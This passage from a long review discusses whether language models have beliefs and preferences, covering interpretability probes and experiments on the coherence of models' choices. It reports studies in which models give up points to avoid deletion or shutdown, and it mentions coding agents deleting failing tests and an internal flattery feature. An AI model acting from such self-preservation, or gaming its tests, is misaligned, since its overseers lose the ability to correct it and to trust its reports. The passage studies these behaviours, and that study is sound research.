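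|---|---|---|
| The model, as an abstract set of weights | Everything it writes in every conversation | Nothing consistent about money, though perhaps to play whatever part the user asks for |
| One of the computers that run it | Pieces of many users' conversations | Nothing an observer could easily identify |
| The thread of a single conversation | The replies in that conversation | To save money in one conversation and spend it in the other |

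Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, concludes that users talk to the thread. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares the thread to an online shopping cart, which a customer can keep using even if no single machine holds it. Similarly, several computers may take turns producing the replies in a conversation, each starting from what the others have written. If the character stays consistent enough, the user is talking to one lasting virtual entity.

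The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects this move, which he associates with Derek Parfit's view that psychological continuity is what matters in a person's survival. Birch also describes the hypothesis that there is a conscious subject behind all the characters. According to *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI*, he adds that ten such subjects might together produce one user's "friend" while also producing millions of other characters.

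An observer who only wants to predict a chess game can ignore this dispute, because he needs the character to want to win only until the game ends. But he can't conclude that "ChatGPT" likes winning without saying whether he means the model or the character. If he means the model, he needs evidence from many conversations.

### When the wording changes the choice

A small change in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires, and suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. The second is that the model may always have the same goal, such as pleasing the user, and pursue it differently in different conversations. In that case, its contradictory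 statements may be lies rather than evidence that it has no beliefs.

The two replies attribute different desires but often predict the same behaviour. A model that wants to win at chess will play well, and so will one that wants to please a user who enjoys a hard game. If the user is a child who would be happier winning, only the model that wants to please should lose on purpose. But someone who thinks each conversation produces a separate agent can say that the agent in this one wanted the child to win. If desires can change freely between conversations, this theory fits almost any behaviour. To make predictions, it must limit these changes, for instance by requiring similar conversations to produce agents with similar desires.

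Neither reply works well if a model picks whichever task the user mentions first, even within one conversation. The best explanation is then a habit of picking the first option, and the model has no preference between poems and accounts. Chalmers accepts that models lack even a minimal kind of belief or desire on subjects where they are too inconsistent, but he thinks they are consistent enough elsewhere for an observer to attribute many to them. Experiments on the coherence of their choices can show how far this consistency extends.

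### Whether the model's answers mean anything

The observer could also ask the model which task it prefers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that its answer would have no literal meaning, because words get their meaning partly from a speaker's intentions and language models don't have the right intentions.

In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is an animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge her statement false. If so, her intention helps to determine what "bat" means here, even though her listeners have good reason to interpret her differently. They extend the argument to all words, since any sound or mark could be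 used under many different conventions, and a speaker's intentions determine which one she is using.

Lederman and Mahowald also connect meaning with intention, at least for new names, but they reason from meaning to intention. They argue that because "Marion Starlight" seems to refer to someone, the model probably had an intention. The disagreement is partly about which is more obvious, that the text has a meaning or that the model has no intentions. An interpretationist can't assume that the model has no intentions, because whether it has any depends on how well attributing them explains its behaviour.

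Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a system trained only on text has no information about what words refer to. Goldstein and Levinstein reply to similar arguments that cats cause people to write about cats, so even a model that has only read about cats is indirectly connected to them. Many models now also process images. These connections give models contact with the world, but they don't explain what would make a model mean one kind of bat and not the other.

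If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model might still have preferences, as a dog can want its dinner without using words. But an observer could no longer treat the model's statements about itself as sincere reports. This would matter more to Davidson's interpreter, who relies on speech, than to Dennett's, who only predicts behaviour.

### Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires

In Chalmers's terms, a system has a quasi-belief that something is true if an appropriate method of interpreting its behaviour would attribute that belief to it. He defines quasi-desires in the same way. An interpretationist would call these real beliefs and desires. Chalmers leaves open whether they are, but he thinks they help to explain behaviour either way. If a model quasi-desires to be helpful and quasi-believes that a certain answer would help most, an observer can expect it to give that answer.

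Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that on this definition ELIZA might quasi-desire to know more about the person it is talking to. He feels that ELIZA and language models differ in kind, and thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has real beliefs. Chalmers could exclude ELIZA by adopting Lederman and Mahowald's standard as part of his "appropriate" method, because a list of stock replies explains ELIZA's behavior better than a desire does. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects more broadly that interpretationism attributes too many mental states to AI systems.

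Speaking of quasi-desires avoids DeVita's complaint because it makes no claim about real mental states, but the problem of underdetermination remains. An observer who can't tell whether a model wants to help users or to please them also can't tell which of these it quasi-wants.

### Solving for desires from the weights

A model's internal workings may provide evidence that its behaviour doesn't. Nobody could know as much about a real person as Lewis's interpreter knows about Karl, but engineers can come much closer with a language model. They know its weights, can record its internal activity as it processes a text, and can rerun it under different conditions. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes to work out a system's beliefs and desires from such facts and relevant facts about its surroundings. He calls this computational interpretation.

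The result would be a log of the system's thoughts. An entry for a chess program might record that the program has the goal of winning, has a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and therefore has the goal of making that move.

Researchers have made more progress with beliefs than with goals. In an experiment discussed by Chalmers and by Goldstein and Levinstein, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They trained a second network, called a probe, to work out the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers altered the internal activity to represent a white piece in place of a black one, the model produced moves that suited the altered board.

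A probe for desires is harder to build than the Othello probe. To train the Othello probe, researchers had to know what was on each square, which they could find out by following the game. They have no such record of what a model wants. They could label its desires using its choices or its own statements, but they would then have to assume that the choices reveal its preferences or that the statements are accurate. Chalmers accepts that it isn't obvious how to extend the method to goals without independent information about them.

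Finding a concept inside a model doesn't show whether the model has a preference either. The concepts "kill" and "humans" would both be active in a model that represented killing humans and in one that represented not killing them. Even if researchers could tell these apart, they would still have to find out whether the model had a goal or only a belief. Researchers studying Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, found an internal feature that was active when the model flattered people. Chalmers points out that the feature might represent a goal of flattering them or just be part of the mechanism that produces flattery.

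In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues found something closer to a preference. It was an internal state that favoured one ending for a line of verse, and changing it changed the model's choice. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and it usually ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

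This state may be an intention about a single line of verse, not a lasting preference for the word "rabbit" over "habit". Even calling it an intention is controversial. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, discuss the objection that an intention is supposed to end deliberation, but in such experiments the rejected word still influences how the model writes the line. They reply that people often choose a plan that leaves them a good alternative. The model may therefore have settled on one ending and kept another in reserve.

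### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that methods for reading a model's internal states are "too fragile" unless researchers combine them with careful tests of behaviour in many contexts. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Her beliefs should depend on the evidence and stay the same across contexts, while what she accepts can depend on the stakes. A probe might find that a model treats a statement as true without showing whether the model believes it or only accepts it. To find out, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see how the model behaves.

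They draw a parallel with research on electric fish. Biologists had studied how the fish responded to electrical signals across the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, the biologists realised that prey produce much narrower signals, and when they tested those, they discovered a filtering mechanism in the fish. Researchers could similarly vary a language model's training, the wording of its instructions, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can see.

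Suppose researchers find that a model has an internal number for each food, and that the number for salad is higher than the number for cake whenever the model recommends salad. If they raise the number for cake, the model recommends cake. The numbers could represent how much the model wants the user to have each food, or how much it believes the user wants each food. Raising the number for cake would have the same effect either way. But if the researchers tell the model that the user loves cake and the number for cake rises, the number is more likely to represent a belief about the user.

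Internal evidence and behaviour can therefore each rule out explanations that the other leaves open, but some explanations fit both. When the model learns that the user loves cake, it may have a new belief and the same desire to please, or it may have gained a new desire for the user to have cake. The researchers could also reverse the sign of every number, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's flipped pair, and conclude that the model picks what it wants least.

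Chalmers acknowledges that theories based on how a system uses a state often don't settle what the state represents. Many theories therefore also rely on the information the state carries. That information may show that a state is about cake, but it helps less to show whether the model wants cake or is trying to avoid it.

Friedman and Duede think researchers can answer many practical questions about a model without deciding whether it has mental states. A company can find out whether a coding agent deletes tests by giving it opportunities to do so. But Friedman and Duede also ask what, if anything, we owe to language models, a question that is harder to answer by observing behaviour alone.

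### Preferences and moral status

On desire-satisfaction theories of welfare, a being's life goes better when it gets what it wants. Goldstein and Levinstein give this as one reason to ask whether language models have desires. On the simplest version of the theory, a coding agent that wants its program to work is better off when the program works, even if the agent feels nothing. Goldstein and Levinstein add that welfare may also require something more, such as consciousness. If it does require consciousness, an unconscious agent's desires don't give it any welfare, and Lederman and Mahowald's argument wouldn't show that language models can be better or worse off. The kind of desire they argue for doesn't require consciousness, and they doubt that language models are conscious.

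The simplest version may also include too much. Chalmers suggests that a thermostat has goals in a generalised sense, because it aims to keep a room at a certain temperature, but few people think a thermostat is worse off when someone opens a window. Someone who doesn't want to require consciousness for welfare could reply that the thermostat has no real desires, because a mechanical description predicts its behaviour just as well. But then a coding agent could lose its welfare if someone discovered an equally simple mechanical description of it, even though the agent hadn't changed. Requiring consciousness avoids this result, but Chalmers thinks it would be harder to work out from a system's mechanisms whether it is conscious than what it believes or wants.

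It also matters which entity has the desires. Suppose a million users each abandon a game of chess against the same model. If every conversation contains a separate agent that wants to win, the users have frustrated a million desires. If there is only one agent and it wants to please people, it may have lost nothing, provided the users stopped because they had enjoyed themselves enough. A user who finished the game and lost would help an agent that wanted to win.

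## Tests of whether language models' choices are coherent

To find out whether a language model prefers poems to accounts, an observer can offer it many such choices and check whether its answers are consistent. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale and concluded that more capable models have more coherent preferences. Later researchers used harder tests and found many inconsistencies, though the tests themselves may have caused some of these.

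### Forced choices between 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they pooled answers from both orders of the two outcomes.

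They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for random variation from one choice to the next. The probability that a model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose writing a poem has an average utility of 1, checking accounts has 0, and both variances are 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should pick the poem about 84 per cent of the time. A program searches for the averages and variances that best match the observed frequencies. The method resembles Boltzmann rationality, except that each outcome has its own amount of noise.

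Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about a sample and then checked how well the fitted utilities predicted other choices. The predictions were more accurate for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Among the largest models, choices were circular in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25 per cent expected if each choice were random.

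The researchers also offered the models gambles, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The fitting method does not guarantee this result, because it estimates a gamble's utility from how often the model picks the gamble, as it does for any other outcome.

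### What a good fit shows

A model with no stable ranking would have failed these tests, because an observer could not have predicted thousands of its choices from one list of utilities. But many of the choices are easy. A model trained on human writing will rarely rank nuclear war above owning a pet parrot, and circular preferences are likely only among outcomes of similar value.

Pooling the two orders also hides one kind of inconsistency. A model that always answers "A" picks the poem when the poem comes first and the accounts when the accounts come first. In the pooled data it picks each one half the time, so the two get equal utilities and the model seems indifferent. This happened to some extent with real models. On a sample of pairs where neither outcome clearly won, GPT-4o often favoured the letter A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B.

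A model can also rank its options consistently today and still be inconsistent over time. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums up to five years later. Hyperbolic discounting fitted the answers of more capable models better. This kind of discounting leads an agent to reverse some of its choices as the dates come nearer.

The finding that attracted most concern was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers calculated this by fitting a curve to the utilities of different numbers of lives, N:

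U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

On such a curve, a small gap in utility can correspond to a large ratio of lives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.2 for both countries. Multiplying the number of lives by ten then adds only 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46, to the utility. If one Japanese life has a utility 0.46 higher than one American life, and the variances are again 0.5, the model picks the Japanese life 68 per cent of the time. This fairly mild tendency corresponds to a ratio of ten American lives to one Japanese life.

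### Seven versions of the same outcome

A model's ranking of a fixed list of outcomes may not extend to new cases. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this by making outcomes gradually better. If a model picks a salad over a slice of cake, it should also pick a better salad over the same cake.

They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write six variants of each, three worse and three better, by changing a single property. They call each series of seven a ladder, and they kept 100 ladders after checking them. They tested ten language models, six of them both with and without reasoning, where the model writes out its thinking before it answers.

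When choosing between two versions on the same ladder, the models picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then compared all seven versions with each of 30 fixed alternatives, asking every question 20 times, ten in each order. This produced 3,000 curves for each model. Each curve shows how often the model picked each version over one alternative, from the worst version to the best, and passes the test if it never falls.

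On average, only 59.5 per cent of curves passed, and models' scores ranged from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent. The lowest was GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The researchers also scored it by a different method. Without it, the average is 62.8 per cent and the lowest score is 25.3 per cent.

The table shows the six models the researchers tested both ways. The last two columns give the percentage of curves with a statistically significant upward trend, including curves that also had a dip.

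| Model | Passed, no reasoning | Passed, reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

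Reasoning raised the pass rate of all three GPT-5.4 models by at least 17 percentage points. It made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron-3-Super, and lowered the score of GLM-4.5-Hybrid.

Larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning, and the small Llama-3.1-8B passed on 60 per cent of curves, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, may make the small model more coherent.

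### What passes the ladder test and what fails it

The pass rate alone is a poor measure of coherence. Here are five curves, with invented numbers, for a model choosing between cake and seven salads that range from wilted to superb.

| Share of choices for salad, from wilted to superb | What might explain it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | It always prefers the cake | Passes |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | It always answers "A" | Passes |
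| 0.10, 0.25, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.95 | It responds to every improvement | Passes |
| 0.10, 0.25, 0.40, 0.55, 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 | It responds to most improvements | Fails |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.95, 1, 1, 1 | It always prefers the salad but gives one stray answer in 140 | Fails |

A flat curve can be reasonable, since someone who loves cake may refuse even the best salad. But it gives no evidence that the model cares how good the salad is. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, and Ajayi and colleagues describe its curves as notably flat. For all six models in the earlier table, fewer curves trended upward when reasoning was on. Some of the improvement from reasoning may therefore come from flatter curves.

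A model that responds to every improvement can also fail because of noise. Suppose its real probability of picking the salad rises in equal steps from 0.2 to 0.8, and its 20 answers at each step are independent. Fewer than three in ten such curves would pass. The researchers set the models' randomness to its lowest level, at which repeated answers tend to agree, so their data probably contained less noise than this. They also define a count of reversals too large for noise to explain, which would be a fairer test, but their headline figures use the strict test.

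Another difficulty is that language models both wrote and checked the ladders. The researchers kept a ladder only if GPT-5.5 could put all seven versions in the right order and nearly always picked the better of any two, so it isn't surprising that similar models did well at the same task.

GPT-5.5 also judged whether each step on a ladder changed only the intended property. Of 146 ladders, 9 clearly passed at every step and 22 clearly failed. The other 115 were inconclusive, and the researchers did not reject ladders for being inconclusive. Some apparent reversals may therefore be sensible responses to other changes in the wording.

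Pass rates were lowest for personal freedom and religion and highest for life and species. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence against simple imprecision, because people disagree more about religion and models may have learned this disagreement. But they had only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species, so a few badly written steps could explain the difference.

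The models clearly weren't choosing at random, since on about 95 per cent of ladders, knowing which version a model had been offered helped to predict held-back choices. A large reversal would still be a real inconsistency. If a model prefers superb salad to good salad, picks good salad over cake and then picks cake over superb salad, its choices form a circle. Models usually responded to improvements, though not at every step, and the experiment doesn't show how many of the reversals are circles.

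### Giving up points to avoid deletion

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested whether models would give up points to avoid a penalty. In their game, a model chooses 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points, and is told to score as many as possible. Choosing 3 also brings a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown or less computing power, at a level from 0 to 10. Another version has no penalty, but choosing 2 earns the model free time. The researchers asked each question 50 times at each level.

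The researchers tested eight models in six scenarios, for a total of 48 combinations. In 23 of these, the level had a statistically significant effect on how often the model took the three points. Five combinations met stricter criteria, which required the change to be both large and orderly. Another 17 showed what the researchers call a weak trade-off, and 26 showed none.

Deletion produced some of the clearest results. Claude Opus 4.1 took the three points when the level of deletion was 0 and gave them up at every higher level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them up only at level 5 and above. We would expect either pattern from an agent that wants points and wants to avoid deletion, with Opus 4.1 less willing to risk deletion.

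The 26 combinations with no trade-off include models that took the three points every time. These models are perfectly consistent and follow the instructions exactly. They may have no preference about being deleted, or they may recognise that answering "3" in a game won't get them deleted. The "weak" group is also misleading, because it includes some very large changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the three points at some levels of shutdown and never took them at others, but its choices didn't change smoothly enough to count as orderly.

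Even an orderly trade-off doesn't show that a model wants to avoid deletion for its own sake, because it might want to survive only to score in later rounds. Mikaelson and colleagues checked this by telling models that it was the final round, and they report patterns that strategy alone doesn't explain. A model might also be imitating the many stories in which machines fear being switched off.

### General principles and particular cases

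Mikaelson and colleagues, citing Tagliabue and Dung (2025), expect a system with genuine preferences to act as it says it would. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) looked for gaps between the principles models state and the choices they make. They asked models 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, and then gave them specific situations in which the same principles seemed to apply.

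Their simplest measure is the gap between how often a model supports a principle in general and how often it follows the principle in particular cases. If a model agrees with a principle nine times in ten but follows it only half the time, the gap is 0.4. The average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Some of these gaps involve no contradiction. One general question is whether people put physical attractiveness before financial success when they choose partners. In the specific version, the model plays Peter, who earns $80,000, and chooses between Veronica, who earns more, and Flora, who is better looking. It is consistent to say that most people care more about looks and that Peter cares more about money.

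Another question asks whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. The model then has to complete a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he", with no neutral option. A better comparison pairs the question of whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five with a scenario in which the model must decide whether a car should swerve and hit one person instead of five.

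Gu and colleagues borrow the term "revealed preferences" from economics for the models' specific choices. But a shopper reveals a preference by buying food, whereas the models only answered another question. Mazeika and colleagues also relied on answers when they asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, so the two kinds of answer often agree. A coding agent that says it would never delete a failing test and then deletes one would be better evidence of a gap between words and actions.

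### School essays, Reddit posts and video scripts

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions, relabelled the options or put the questions after a long piece of unrelated programming work. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the task. They asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video diary script, and with no task. The models could reason briefly before choosing.

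The researchers used 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in different regions, sums of money and changes to the AI itself. The overall rankings in different settings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical. But 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings.

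Random variation is unlikely to explain most of these changes. In a related experiment, models compared countries on questions such as which has better vibes or is more democratic. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task made a significant difference in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 10 per cent for rewording the question and 5 per cent for changing the model's randomness.

Trhlik and colleagues also set the utility of "no change" to 0 and divided the utility of one outcome by that of another. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest, while any two settings differed on average by a factor of about 1.55. For some pairs, the ratio changed by a factor of more than 20, but a ratio can change enormously when its denominator is close to 0.

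A model may choose differently because its preferences have changed, or because it has a different idea of what the user wants. Trhlik and colleagues leave open which explanation is right. The second is especially likely for the video script, because the model has to write it in the first person for the user to read aloud. Writing different things for different users need not mean that the model's own preferences have changed.

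A model's answers can be stable even when they don't express its own preferences. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine models where travellers of various ages and levels of education would choose to fly. When they repeated a question, each model soon settled on a few favourite destinations. These favourites differed between models, and answers varied more between Llama models of different sizes than between versions of the prompt given to any one model. The models were predicting the choices of imaginary travellers, so an observer can't tell from consistency alone whose preferences a model's answers describe.

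### Which failures count against having preferences

People fail many of these tests, and we don't usually conclude that they want nothing. The Dutch adults who divided points between two accounts were often inconsistent, but they evidently wanted money. Whether a failure is evidence that a language model lacks preferences depends on what causes it.

Noise in a model's choices is the weakest evidence against its having preferences. An observer can detect it by repeating a question word for word. A model that picks the poem 84 per cent of the time is unreliable, but it still ranks the poem higher. If it picks the poem about half the time, the observer has no evidence of a preference either way.

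Choices that depend on the order of the options are harder to judge. A model that always picks the first option may be indifferent between the options, like a shopper who takes the nearer of two identical tins. The observer can check by making one option slightly better. If the model was indifferent, it should then pick the better option wherever it appears.

If the model still picks whatever comes first, it may have no ranking of two very different goods, or it may be following a habit unrelated to the goods. Larger improvements to one option can help distinguish these explanations, because a model whose choices depend on the options should eventually choose the improved one even when it comes second. Ajayi and colleagues' ladders would allow this check if the observer examined the two orders separately. A model that follows such a habit on every subject has no preferences that its choices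 could reveal. If it does so only when the options are close, it resembles Joe in the cafeteria, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front but presumably wouldn't take something inedible.

Changes in a model's choices between roles are evidence against attributing one detailed ranking to it in all its conversations. They are much weaker evidence against attributing preferences to the character in a single conversation, or attributing to the model a general aim of writing what the task requires. A model given no task is still answering a user in the role its developers trained it to play, so its answers don't show what it would choose for itself. Trhlik and colleagues found that, when given no task, all five models ranked countries of the Global North higher than they did on average.

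The conflict is real if the model's choices still form a circle when it plays one role, gives the same answers each time, and isn't affected by the order or wording. None of these experiments counts such cases separately. People have such conflicts too. Most of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students put prices on two bets that contradicted their choice between them, so we can't say which bet they preferred, but we can say that they preferred either bet to losing a dollar.

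We also know much more about the students than about the models. We can see the students work, spend money and complain when they lose it, while most of the evidence about the models in these experiments is single letters and digits. Circular choices should therefore raise more doubt about a model than about a person, but mainly about the options in the circle. A model whose choices among two salads and a slice of cake are circular may still choose any of the three over a nuclear war every time.
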